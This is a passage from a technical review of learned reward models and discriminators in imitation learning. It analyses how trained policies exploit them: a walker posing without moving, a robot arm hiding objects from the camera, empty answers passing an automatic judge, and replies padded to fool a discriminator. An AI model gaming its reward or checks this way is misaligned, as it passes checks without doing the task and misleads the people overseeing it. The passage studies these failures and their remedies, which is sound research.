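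In the first task, a two-legged walker was supposed to move forward. It stood still in a walking pose, and the reward model kept predicting a high reward. In the second, a robot arm had to lift a banana-shaped object. The arm dropped the object, but its gripper was outside the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. In the third, the arm had to stack a red cube on a blue one. It blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

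These failures are clear from the pictures and can be checked independently against the simulator's programmed reward. The policies learned these behaviours by training on the model's reward, so the behaviours are exploits, not just scoring errors.

To isolate the effect of the reward model, Xu and Denil gave the policy a compact description of the simulator's state but gave the reward model only images. This unusual setup let the policy act on information that the reward model lacked.

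A common defence against such errors is to train several reward models from different starting points and use the lowest of their predictions. A state then wrongly receives a high reward only if every model makes the same mistake. This helped at first on the walker task, but the policy soon deteriorated. Xu and Denil conclude that none of the models was reliable. This suggests the errors came from gaps in the shared data rather than quirks of one network.

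The proposed remedy, which withholds reward in unfamiliar states, was much more accurate on the same pictures. It predicted no reward once the walker had stopped, and suppressed the reward as soon as the gripper left the view. Because these pictures came from policies trained against the other model, the comparison shows only that the remedy catches that model's exploits. A policy trained against the remedy might find new ones. More direct evidence is that policies trained with the remedy did almost as well on lifting as policies trained on the true reward.

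A co-trained discriminator should also correct these exploits. If its positive examples always show the cubes, for instance, the ideal score for images without cubes is 0 once the arm has started hiding them. Xu and Denil's separate tests of adversarial imitation on the lifting task are consistent with this. Discriminators trained alongside the policy gave a set of held-out failures success probabilities near zero. But no policy had selected those failures for earning high reward, so they are an easier test than an exploit.

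### Success classifiers for real robots

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested several ways to prevent a policy from exploiting a classifier that learns from pictures of a finished task. They used a real robot arm that had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf, and they provided 80 examples of success for each task.

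| Reward model | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with no further training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier plus answers from a person | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Co-trained discriminator | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Co-trained discriminator plus answers from a person | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure is a success rate over ten trials. Zeros are often taken as signs of exploitation, though a success rate can't show whether a robot failed because it exploited the classifier or because the classifier gave it too little reward to learn from.

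Asking a person is a better way to find false positives. At regular intervals, Singh and colleagues showed someone the highest-scoring state since the last question and asked whether it was a success. They chose this rule because a policy is trained to reach high-scoring states, so only those states can be harmful false positives. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain worked less well. Any state that the classifier accepts but the person rejects is a documented false positive. A run needed only 25 to 75 questions, so recording the rejected images would take little effort.

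Co-training failed completely on the mug task, probably because the discriminator recognised too few successes, not because of a false positive. The co-trained discriminator already treated all of the policy's states as failures, so when Singh and colleagues added human answers, they kept only the "yes" answers. Those extra examples of success raised the result from 0% to 100%.

The cloth task produced a clear exploit, but the reward was a formula, not a learned model. For comparison, Singh and colleagues rewarded the robot for bringing its gripper close to a target position. The robot moved the gripper straight there without draping the cloth. The reward did not depend on the cloth, so it did not distinguish this failure from a success.

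The earlier simulated experiments by Fu and colleagues leave a similar uncertainty. They trained a four-legged robot to crawl to a goal 3 metres away, using a classifier whose negative examples came from a random policy. The robot finished an average of 2.7 or 3.9 metres from the goal, depending on the training objective. With a co-trained discriminator, it finished about 0.6 metres away. We would expect a robot attracted to a false positive to end up farther from the goal than it began, but a robot that had learned nothing useful might do the same.

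### Finding a false positive and reaching one

Researchers found all the exploits described so far because a policy produced them. They can also search for false positives directly by giving a trained discriminator inputs they choose.

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar (2025), in *Limitation Learning*, trained a GAIL model on film dialogue. The policy received a line of up to five tokens (words or punctuation marks) and produced a reply. The discriminator saw the preceding line and learned to tell the policy's replies from those in the films. It was trained alongside the policy and took language as input, but film lines are not instructions, so there was no definite test of success. The researchers read the replies and judged whether they made sense.

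When the discriminator was given random sequences of five tokens as replies, it correctly assigned most of them a low reward but gave a few a high one. Those few were false positives, though the test does not show that the policy would ever have used them.

Reinforcement learning makes a reply more likely only after the policy has tried it and received a reward. The vocabulary had 1,929 tokens, which allows about 27 quadrillion five-token sequences. Even if only one in a million fooled the discriminator, there would be billions of false positives. But the policy had first learned to copy real dialogue, so it would give most of these sequences a negligible probability. If it had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a particular sequence each time it replied, and tried one reply for each of the 12,000 lines used in adversarial training, it would have about a 1 in 83,000 chance of ever producing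 that sequence.

Co-training widens the difference because it corrects only the false positives that the policy reaches. By the end of training, an exploit from the middle of training may have disappeared, so probing the finished discriminator tends to find errors that the policy has not reached. These errors matter most if a different policy later trains on the same discriminator, because that policy may reach them.

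Kasmanoff and Zalkikar also list the policy's own highest-rewarded replies, which are better evidence of exploitation than the random sequences. Some make sense, such as "ok what ?" in answer to "i was just wondering", but others do not, such as "she good ?" in answer to "alone at last". Many of these replies combined words with a question mark, while the lowest-rewarded replies were often only question marks. The researchers infer that the discriminator rewarded replies for containing both words and punctuation. The policy evidently produced these replies, but the list does not show whether the reward made them more frequent.

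Chance also affects which errors a policy finds. *Checking the Checkers* summarises an experiment in which a language model learned mathematics from an automatic judge's verdicts. The policy found wrong outputs that the judge accepted, and 88% of these false positives were empty answers. Although an empty answer is easy to produce, training collapsed in only five of ten runs.

Searching for the states that a reward-seeking policy would prefer combines the two approaches. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) does this for a simulated agent that has to navigate to a goal region on a plane. The method generates imaginary behaviour with the highest predicted reward, and a person labels it before the agent is deployed. Reward models trained in other ways wrongly rewarded continuing up and to the right, past the goal. Tests on recorded states with known correct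 labels confirmed these errors, and the method made such false positives rare. The reward model was not trained against a policy and received no instructions, but the same kind of search could be applied to a language-conditioned discriminator.

### What kind of error each case involves

The table groups the named states by the three sources of error: extrapolating beyond the data, ignoring part of the input, and lacking facts that the input doesn't show. It also includes the misled classifier from Li and colleagues.

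| State that received a high reward | Co-trained | Language input | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an instruction (*Imitating Interactive Intelligence*) | Yes | Yes | None of the three |
| Incoherent replies to film dialogue (Kasmanoff and Zalkikar) | Yes | Yes, but no instructions | Neglected meaning; extrapolation for random replies |
| Right horizontal position, wrong place (Li and colleagues) | Yes | No | Extrapolation |
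| Moving on past the goal (*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*) | No | No | Extrapolation |
| Walking pose without movement (Xu and Denil) | No | No | Extrapolation |
| Object dropped, gripper out of view (Xu and Denil) | No | No | Hidden fact and extrapolation |
| All objects hidden by the arm (Xu and Denil) | No | No | Hidden fact and extrapolation |
| Gripper at its target, cloth not draped (Singh and colleagues) | No, programmed | No | Hidden fact |

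The walker does not belong with the hidden facts, even though a still picture does not show speed. Xu and Denil's remedy used the same input as the reward model and withheld the reward when the walker stopped, so the input must have contained some sign that the state was unusual, which the original model failed to use.

The two camera exploits arose partly from the images and partly from the reward model. An image in which the arm covers the cubes cannot show whether they are stacked, so no model could judge success from it. But a model could detect that the image was unlike any success in its data and withhold the reward, which is how the remedy worked. The policy would lose little reward as long as genuine successes remain visible. This would not have worked in the cloth task, because the gripper's position was the same whether or not the cloth lay properly.

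People and the agent behave alike before the instruction, so the discriminator is correct to score waiting near 0.5. The agent is rewarded for waiting because of the formula that converts this score into a reward.

None of these cases shows a policy earning reward for moving the wrong object, or one of the wrong colour, because the discriminator ignored a word in the instruction. This error, the most specific to instruction-following, remains a prediction. Researchers could test for it with the colour test from the playroom. They would take episodes that human judges marked as failures, replace each instruction with one describing what the agent did, and compare the discriminator's scores. If a failure scored as highly under the original instruction as under the corrected one, the discriminator would have ignored the words that differ.

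## Labelling every state the policy reaches as a failure

GAIL and the basic version of AGILE label everything the policy does as a negative example, whether or not it satisfies the instruction. Separating successes from failures first would require a reliable judge, and that judge could reward the policy directly, without a discriminator.

Labelling every state the policy reaches as a failure also defends against exploits. Singh and colleagues argue that how much a policy exploits a success classifier depends strongly on the choice of negative examples, and that only a set covering the entire state space rules out exploitation. Collecting such a set is infeasible for camera images, but the policy's recent states are a practical substitute because they include any exploit the policy is currently using.

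Early in training the labels are almost all correct, since an untrained policy almost always fails. They get worse as the policy gets better.

### How success spoils the labels

Suppose every positive example is a success and the policy succeeds in a fraction *m* of its episodes. If the discriminator can only tell success from failure, its ideal score for a success is 1/(1 + *m*). When the policy succeeds 90% of the time, that score is 0.53, which is enough to earn AGILE's reward, so mislabelled successes alone do limited harm to such a crude discriminator.

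But camera images also record the lighting, the scratches on a robot's gripper and objects that the instruction does not mention. If any of these differs reliably between the dataset and the policy's experience, the discriminator can use it to tell a demonstrated success from one of the policy's own. Without such a feature, its loss cannot fall below

$$(1+m)\ln(1+m)-m\ln m,$$

and with one it can reach zero.

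| Policy's success rate | Ideal score for a success, without the irrelevant feature | Loss that the irrelevant feature could remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.31 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.39 |

The irrelevant feature gives the discriminator almost no benefit at a 1% success rate, but more than twenty times as much at 90%. The same formula gives the benefit of learning a neglected colour word. Because the loss does not distinguish between the two features, training that can teach a discriminator to use every word of an instruction can also teach it to use scratches on a gripper.

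Żołna and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the policy is perfect. The discriminator can then reduce its loss only by overfitting to quirks of the demonstrations, and as a result it may give the policy's successes as little reward as its failures.

Bahdanau and colleagues observed the same pattern in GridLU. When they kept a larger share of the buffer as negative examples, including more of the highest-scoring states, the policy learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million training steps.

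### Removing the mislabelled successes

To measure the harm, Żołna and colleagues used BabyAI's programmed verifier to delete successful trajectories from the negative examples, a method they call Oracle Filtering. The policy still received only the discriminator's reward, not the verifier's output. They compared Oracle Filtering with a version of GAIL that treats all of the policy's trajectories as failures, and with behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions without a discriminator.

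The three main levels differ in their instructions. GoToLocal instructions name an object by colour and type, PickupLoc instructions may also give its location, and PutNextLocal instructions are to put one object next to another. The full set for each level had between 125,000 and 354,000 demonstrations, the number behavioural cloning needed to succeed more than 99% of the time.

| Level | Demonstrations used | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | GAIL with Oracle Filtering |
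|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 1/64 | 67.3% | 52.3% | 99.5% |
| GoToLocal | All | 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| PickupLoc | 1/64 | 65.2% | 60.4% | 98.2% |
| PickupLoc | All | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| PutNextLocal | 1/64 | 26.8% | 26.9% | 66.7% |
| PutNextLocal | All | 99.9% | 94.9% | 97.4% |

Filtering helped most when demonstrations were scarce. For GoToLocal, 1/64 of the set is about 2,000 trajectories, and a network can memorise their quirks more easily than those of the full 125,000. With 1/64 of the demonstrations, GAIL did worse than behavioural cloning on two of the three levels.

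PutNextLocal stayed below the 99% mark at every size, so mislabelled successes were not the only obstacle there. Training on swapped instructions, which uses no verifier, did better on that level.

The harm doesn't depend on having many instructions. On GoToRedBall, where the instruction is always to go to a red ball, filtering raised success from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest set.

Wrong positive labels also lowered success rates. When Żołna and colleagues added unfinished trajectories to both the positive and negative sets, GAIL's success fell from 98.7% to 93.6% on GoToLocal and from 94.9% to 85.0% on PutNextLocal. An unfinished demonstration usually does not satisfy the instruction, so labelling it positive trains the discriminator to accept a failure. This should directly produce false positives, although the paper reports only success rates.

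*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) describes a robotics experiment that deliberately varied the share of wrong labels. The researchers trained a discriminator to separate successful from failed episodes, using a success signal from the simulator or a person. When they replaced some of the failures among the negative examples with successes, the policy learned more slowly, and the slowdown grew with the share replaced. The replacements also left the discriminator with fewer real failures to learn from, which may explain part of the slowdown.

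Blanket labelling did no visible harm in one case from the same study. On two simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations, a policy trained from scratch learned as well with plain GAIL as with correctly sorted episodes. Tsao and colleagues suggest that the two methods had nearly the same training examples, because the policy began with no successes, and that the tasks were simple enough for a few examples to define success. When they fine-tuned policies that already succeeded some of the time, their method did better than a GAIL variant that labelled all new episodes as negative. But that variant also never added new positive examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

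### A discriminator that memorised block positions

Success rates do not show which features a discriminator uses. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, identified one such feature. They trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task and no language. GAIL learned the simplest task, lifting a red cube. When the researchers added irrelevant blue and green blocks to the scene, every version of GAIL they tried did worse, while behavioural cloning did about as well as before.

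The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks started in each of the 100 demonstrations. It classified any image with the blocks in another arrangement as coming from the policy.

Two tests support this explanation. In the first, the policy's training episodes started from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the two apart. GAIL with early stopping (described below) then did much better, even though the evaluation still used new positions. In the second, the researchers recorded 25 more human demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator's scores approached 1 for the original demonstrations but were below 0.5 for the new ones, which also showed humans succeeding, because the blocks had started in unfamiliar places.

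The researchers also measured how much a policy could learn from a reward that perfectly separates expert from agent, giving 1 to every demonstration frame and 0 to every frame from the policy. On the plain lifting task, the policy scored about half as much as one trained with their own method. With distractors, it averaged less than 5 out of a possible 200. Since the policy's own behaviour earned no reward in training, whatever it learned probably came from the demonstrations, which the researchers had mixed into its training data with their reward of 1.

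Partial success is weak evidence that a discriminator's reward is informative. In a control run for *TAD*, a robot policy rewarded with random noise instead of a discriminator's score peaked at 42% success in its training episodes.

### Training the discriminator to ignore the scene

TRAIL, the method proposed in the robot-arm paper, trains the discriminator not to use features that distinguish the expert from the policy before either has done anything. The designer chooses two *constraining sets*, one from the demonstrations and one from the policy, that differ only in irrelevant features. By default, these are the first 10 frames of each episode, when the arm has barely moved.

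Let *G*(*s*<sub>E</sub>, *s*<sub>A</sub>) be GAIL's usual discriminator objective for a batch of demonstration frames *s*<sub>E</sub> and policy frames *s*<sub>A</sub>. *G* is higher when the discriminator separates the two kinds of frame better.

TRAIL's discriminator maximises

$$G(s_E,s_A)-\mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)\ge\tfrac12\big]\;G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A),$$

where the hats mark frames from the constraining sets. Accuracy is the average of two shares: demonstration frames that score at least 0.5, and policy frames that score below 0.5. The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As long as the discriminator sorts the early frames at least as well as a coin toss, the second term trains it to sort them worse. Below that level the term switches off. A discriminator that was always wrong would still be using the irrelevant feature, only with the sign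 reversed.

If the distractors' positions identify a demonstration at frame 5, the second term penalises the discriminator for using them. The discriminator can still use the red cube's position relative to the gripper, because that changes only later, as the arm performs the task. TRAIL lifted the cube despite the distractors and did better than the human demonstrators. Its discriminator also scored the 25 new demonstrations much like the old ones.

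Choosing the frames requires some knowledge of the task. Performance was similar with 1 to 20 early frames but declined gradually with more, presumably because later frames show the arm approaching the cube, so the discriminator also unlearns relevant features. Recording a random policy in both the expert's and the agent's setting gave equally good constraining sets but required collecting more data.

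*Actor early stopping* also keeps successes out of the negative examples, by ending a training episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median so far for 10 steps in a row. The buffer then holds few finished tasks, so completing the task still distinguishes the expert from the policy. With this addition alone, GAIL reached human performance on three tasks without distractors. Stopping on the true reward worked better, and a fixed stopping time worked only when tuned to the task.

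The stopping rule uses the discriminator's own score, so it ends an episode early whether the policy has succeeded or has exploited an error in the discriminator. In the second case, the buffer receives fewer negative examples of the wrongly accepted state than it would if the episode continued. Each such episode still adds at least ten steps of high-scoring behaviour to the buffer, so some correction is still possible.

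### Why general regularisation falls short

Regularisation is any restriction that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Data augmentation, for example, alters the training images at random. Żołna and colleagues varied brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the images, and added noise. The table gives the approximate best reward, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training.

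| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with distractors | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift with distractors | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With distractors, neither augmentation nor the constraining sets worked alone, possibly because the constraining sets remove only differences that also hold for images the discriminator has not memorised, and augmentation makes memorising harder.

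Other restrictions act on the network itself. In AGILE, Bahdanau and colleagues found it crucial to cap the discriminator's weights, shrinking each unit's incoming weights to a length of at most 1 after every update. Spectral normalisation, a related limit on each layer's weights, did slightly better than plain GAIL on the robot tasks but still failed with distractors. Training only a tiny discriminator on top of a fixed, random image network worked better. With early stopping, it beat behavioural cloning on the distractor task but did not beat TRAIL.

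The researchers expect such failures in general because the discriminator must be able to locate the red cube to reward lifting it, and a network that can locate one block can locate the others. Limiting the network's overall capacity does not make it track only the block that matters.

A systematic difference is even harder to remove. In another test, the gripper in the demonstrations was a different shade from the policy's, as might happen after a real robot gets scratched. The shade distinguishes the two sources in new images as well as old ones, so a discriminator that learns it is not overfitting in the usual sense. GAIL with early stopping got worse despite the augmentation, while TRAIL again did better than the demonstrators.

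Żołna and colleagues say that strong regularisation may even make matters worse, because the irrelevant feature is often the easier one to learn. For example, an information bottleneck limits how much the discriminator's internal representation can retain about its input. Recording whether the gripper is light or dark takes a single bit, while recording a cube's position takes many, so a tight bottleneck might keep the shade and discard the position. The researchers did not test a bottleneck. They draw on research into causality to argue that when the data alone cannot separate a relevant feature from an irrelevant one, someone has to supply an extra assumption, which they do through the constraining sets.

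Ovinnikov and Buhmann instead assume that a relevant feature predicts the label equally well in every setting. They split the data into settings, such as demonstrations from different experts, and add a penalty to the discriminator's loss. The penalty is the squared rate at which a setting's loss changes as all the discriminator's outputs are scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when no rescaling would improve the fit in that setting. A feature that separates expert from policy in one setting but not in another is penalized because it makes the outputs too confident in one of them.

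On a simulated four-legged robot, the penalty raised GAIL's average return from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. It also improved the average on three other simulated robots, though results varied widely between runs. In a simple navigation task the effect was mixed, and the unpenalised discriminator did best in one of the GAIL configurations. Returns alone also don't show which features the discriminator stopped using. The assumption doesn't cover irrelevant features that predict the label equally well in all settings. For example, if the gripper is dark in every demonstration and light in every policy episode, the penalty does not stop the discriminator from using its shade.

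### When an irrelevant feature can be exploited

All of this mostly makes the discriminator reject too much. When it can identify the policy by something other than the task, successes and failures both score near 0, so no behavior earns the policy more reward than any other. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening with simulated humanoids that learned to copy recorded movements. The researchers paused the policy and retrained the discriminator, which soon separated the policy's movements from the expert's almost perfectly. Its scores for the policy's movements fell to zero.

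An early configuration of *TAD* had a similar outcome. The policy followed instructions, but the discriminator received only states and actions. The discriminator reached about 99.8% accuracy, and the policy's success rate stayed near its starting level, at 25.4%. A weaker discriminator with 70–80% accuracy did not help. The policy's training may be part of the cause, though, because success later rose to 68.8% in a run that kept a later discriminator design and raised the policy's learning rate.

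A policy can exploit an irrelevant feature only if it can control that feature. Suppose whoever built a GridLU dataset always put the agent's marker in the same corner before saving the grid, and the discriminator learned to rely only on whether the marker is there. If the marker is in that corner in 30% of the buffer, the ideal score for a corner state is 1/1.3, or 0.77. The policy then earns full reward for moving to the corner without touching the blocks.

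The more the policy uses this exploit, the more the discriminator gains by learning to use the blocks as a feature, as with a neglected colour word. This correction does not happen when a feature is outside the policy's control. The policy cannot change the shade of its gripper, so the discriminator can keep identifying it by that shade, and the missing reward does not return. Żołna and colleagues also describe features beyond the agent's control, such as starting conditions and overall brightness, as especially difficult.

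The policy does not choose where the distractor blocks start, but the arm could in principle push them into one of the 100 memorised arrangements. The researchers describe no policy that did so. Such a policy would have to move two blocks accurately before earning any reward, which is probably harder than lifting the cube.

The size of an action is much easier to control. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a simulated table game in which each player steers a peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while the policy could go up to 1.0 and was at that limit on 99.65% of steps. The researchers warn that the discriminator may have told the expert and policy apart by action size alone. If so, a policy could have fooled it by moving at the expert's speed without playing well.

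The policy instead stayed at full speed and drifted passively towards the centre. The discriminator also may not have used action size at all. Its accuracy was only 55–60%, when such a large difference in action size should have allowed much higher accuracy. However, the researchers froze its training whenever it became too accurate on the policy's samples, which could also have kept its accuracy low.

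One obvious way a language model could fool the discriminator is by writing longer responses. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a discriminator on eight properties of a response, including its length, its topics, and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. If the expert's responses were longer than the model's, the reward could favour length, and a model can easily write more without answering better. This discriminator is simple enough for researchers to see the weight it gives each property, so they could check whether it rewards length before checking whether the model's responses have grown longer.

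None of these experiments shows a policy learning to earn reward for a failure by producing an irrelevant feature. Ovinnikov and Buhmann argue that policies will do this and compare it to reward hacking, but their experiments do not isolate this behaviour. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar's film-dialogue model comes closest, but there is no evidence that its reward made the favoured replies more common.

Mislabelled successes can also lead to false positives even when no irrelevant feature is involved, because they take away the reward for solutions the policy has mastered. The most direct evidence of a link comes from GridLU, where Bahdanau and colleagues measured a late rise in false positives when they discarded too few high-scoring states. Keeping those states should have helped the discriminator to correct exploits, since exploits score highly too. The rise suggests that the harm from the mislabelled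 successes among them outweighed the benefit of the extra exploits.

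## Sparing the policy's probable successes from the failure label

Żołna and colleagues used a programmed verifier to delete mislabelled successes, but an agent that must learn its reward has no such verifier. Its training has to rely on a guess about which of the policy's states are successes, or how many are. AGILE treats the highest-scoring buffer examples as probable successes and discards them. Positive-unlabelled learning keeps every example but corrects the loss for an assumed share of successes. Both methods depend on a number chosen before training, and if that number is wrong, either can spare a false positive from the failure label along with the successes.

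### Discarding the highest scores

For each discriminator update, Bahdanau and colleagues draw a random sample of pairs from the buffer and rank them by score. They discard the top 1 − ρ of the sample and use the rest as negative examples. The anticipated negative rate, ρ, is a guess at the share of the policy's states that are failures. At ρ = 25%, they drop three quarters of the sample. Keeping the whole sample (ρ = 100%) clearly hampered the reward model's learning in preliminary experiments. They warn that setting ρ too low may remove the most informative negative examples, and they recommend tuning it for each task.

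The filter applies one cut-off to the whole sample, which mixes pairs from many of the 990 instructions. It therefore removes most of the pairs for an instruction that the policy has mastered and few for one that it always fails, which makes the filter more flexible than a single ρ suggests. But it also removes many pairs for an instruction with a well-rewarded exploit, and those are the pairs that could correct the exploit.

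The published pseudocode probably has an error in the sample size, which it gives as *B*/(2(1 − ρ)), where *B* is the batch size of 256. According to the pseudocode, half a batch, or 128 pairs, remains after the cut, but at ρ = 25% the formula gives 171 pairs, of which only 43 would remain. Keeping 128 requires a sample of *B*/(2ρ), or 512. The two formulas agree only at ρ = 50%. If the code followed the printed formula, positive examples would outnumber negative ones by three to one at ρ = 25%, which would make the discriminator more lenient. At ρ = 75%, the imbalance would be reversed.

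### What the filter hides

A genuine success and an exploit both have high scores, so the filter discards the non-goal states that fool the discriminator best.

Suppose that early in training the buffer contains 10% goal states, 30% states from a single exploit and 60% ordinary failures, and that the discriminator scores them in that order, highest first. With ρ = 25%, the filter discards the top-scoring 75%, which includes every goal state and every exploit state, so the discriminator gets no negative examples of the exploit. With ρ = 75%, the filter discards the goal states and half of the exploit states. The remaining exploit states make up 20% of the negative examples (15 of 75 percentage points).

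Later, the policy has abandoned the exploit and 70% of the buffer consists of goal states. With ρ = 75%, the filter removes only 25 of those 70 percentage points. The remaining 45 make up 60% of the negative examples, so 60% of the negatives are successes mislabelled as failures. With ρ = 25%, the filter removes all the goal states and no successes are mislabelled.

| Buffer | ρ | Exploit states among the negatives | Mislabelled successes among the negatives |
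|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 10% goals, 30% exploit | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Early: 10% goals, 30% exploit | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| Late: 70% goals, no exploit | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Late: 70% goals, no exploit | 75% | 0% | 60% |

Let *g* be the share of goal states in the buffer and *e* the share of exploit states. The negatives contain no successes if *g* is at most 1 − ρ, and they contain some exploit states if *g* + *e* is greater than 1 − ρ. Both conditions hold when

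$$1-g-e<\rho\le 1-g.$$

In the early buffer, ρ must therefore lie between 60% and 90%. If the late buffer still contained 10% exploit states, ρ would have to lie between 20% and 30%. No single value fits both ranges, so ρ should fall as the policy improves, but AGILE keeps it fixed.

Late in training, a filter that discards too little is hardly better than no filter. When 70% of the negative examples are successes, an irrelevant feature that separates the policy's states from the dataset's could reduce the discriminator's loss by 1.15. Discarding a quarter of the buffer (ρ = 75%) lowers that reduction to 1.06, which weakens the incentive to use the feature by only about 8%.

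The example also assumes that goal states score higher than exploit states. If exploit states scored higher, then in a late buffer with 70% goal states and 10% exploit states, ρ = 25% would discard all the exploit states and most of the goal states. The remaining goal states, 5% of the buffer, would enter training as failures.

### Results in GridLU-Relations

Bahdanau and colleagues got their best results at ρ = 25%, where the policy's success rate and the discriminator's accuracy both reached 99.5%. Larger values sped up early learning in both networks but led to the decline after 100 to 200 million steps, as expected from the worked example of mislabelled successes.

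The discriminator wrongly rejected successes in fewer than 3% of its verdicts throughout training. False positives were much more common, at 20–50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on ρ. Smaller values of ρ probably produced the higher early rates, since larger values made the discriminator more accurate at this stage and nearly all of its errors were false positives. This is consistent with the filter removing exploits along with successes, because a smaller ρ removes more exploits from the examples labelled as failures.

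Later in training, the order reversed. The paper states that false positives increased "for insufficiently small values of ρ", meaning values that were not small enough rather than too small. This reading matches the later drop in accuracy at larger ρ.

Successes could sometimes have lost their reward even though the rate of wrong rejections was low. A policy tends to leave states that stop giving reward, and those states then no longer appear in the error count. The loss of reward could therefore push the policy towards false positives without producing many recorded rejections.

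### Whether early false positives help

AGILE's policy learned the task more easily than a policy trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that early false positives acted as a curriculum, a sequence of tasks from easy to hard. Reward is easy to get at first and becomes rarer as the discriminator improves, whereas the true reward is zero until the policy reaches a perfect goal state.

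The comparison supports part of this explanation. AGILE's reward differs from the true reward only where the discriminator is wrong, and wrong rejections can only withhold reward, so AGILE's advantage probably came from false positives. Rare reward was also an obstacle. When Bahdanau and colleagues also trained the true-reward policy to predict when reward would arrive, its success rose to 99.9%, slightly above AGILE's.

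But a curriculum also requires the false positives to lie on the way to the goal, as a circle two cells above the square would. Reward for unrelated states might have helped just as much by making the policy more active. Rewarding a policy for randomly chosen non-goal states, at the rate of AGILE's early errors, would help separate the two explanations. If that policy learned as quickly as AGILE's, the false positives would not need to be near misses.

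Any benefit also depends on continued training to remove the errors, and the reward models in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* had no such training.

### Why the blind spot was not fatal

At ρ = 25%, goal states and exploits could together fill three quarters of the buffer without any exploit state becoming a negative example. Yet almost all the false positives disappeared. Several features of the task and network design may explain this, although the experiments did not test them separately.

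The discriminator can learn to reject an exploit from examples of other failures. Its default network has a module for each word, such as "above" or "red", and uses the same module in every instruction. If the filter discards an example with a red circle two cells above a blue square, a lower-scoring example of the same mistake with a green triangle may remain and train the same "above" module. Bahdanau and colleagues also held out 10% of the instructions from training and found that the agent performed equally well on them, so what the networks learned carried over to new instructions. But the modules cannot be the whole explanation, because a network that read each instruction as a plain sequence of words still reached 97.5% success at the same ρ.

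As the policy succeeds more often, the filter also discards fewer exploits, because goal states make up more of the discarded share and lower-scoring states return to the negatives. A policy that reaches a goal at step 9 of a 30-step episode and stays there spends 22 steps, or 73% of the episode, in goal states. With ρ = 25%, the filter discards those states and very little else, so most remaining exploits become negative examples. With ρ = 75%, about 64% of the negatives would be mislabelled successes. This may explain why 25% worked best in GridLU. If the policy needed 25 of the 30 steps to reach a goal, ρ would have to be much larger.

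Finally, an exploit can become too common for the filter to keep it out of the negative examples. If it filled 85% of the buffer, examples equal to 10% of the buffer would remain after the cut and make up 40% of the negatives. Training on them would lower the exploit's score, and once it ranked below other failures, the filter would no longer exclude it.

### Treating the policy's states as unlabelled

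Xu and Denil use positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from known positive examples and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. The expert's demonstrations are the positive examples, and the policy's states are the mixture. The method does not try to identify individual successes.

Let η, the positive class prior, be the share of successes among the policy's states. If someone had sorted those states, the discriminator could minimise

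$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[-\log D]+(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}[-\log(1-D)].$$

Nobody has sorted them, so the second average is unknown. But if the discriminator labels every policy state a failure, the resulting loss is a weighted average over the two groups:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[-\log(1-D)]=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[-\log(1-D)]+(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}[-\log(1-D)].$$

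Xu and Denil use the expert's states in place of the successes and rearrange:

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}[-\log(1-D)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[-\log(1-D)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log(1-D)].$$

Both averages on the right are available. Suppose that 40% of the policy's states are successes, and that the discriminator gives every success 0.9 and every failure 0.2. Labelling all the policy's states as failures produces an average loss of 0.4 × 2.30 + 0.6 × 0.22, or about 1.05, of which the successes account for 0.92. The expert's states also score 0.9, so their average loss under the failure label is 2.30. Subtracting 0.4 × 2.30 therefore removes the successes' 0.92 without identifying which states were successes, and leaves the 0.13 from real failures.

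It does assume that the policy's successes resemble the expert's. In terms of the densities *p* among the positive examples and *q* in the buffer, the corrected loss gives the ideal score

$$D^*(s)=\frac{\eta\,p(s)}{q(s)}\qquad\text{when } q(s)\ge\eta\,p(s).$$

If a success by the policy appears in no demonstration, it has *p* = 0, so its ideal score is still 0. The discriminator has to generalise to accept it, as it does under the basic loss.

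When *q* is smaller than η*p*, the loss has no minimum. For a demonstrated state that the policy never visits, the loss keeps falling without limit as the score approaches 1. A large network can therefore go on reducing its loss by memorising the demonstrations. Xu and Denil prevent this with a correction from earlier work on positive-unlabelled learning:

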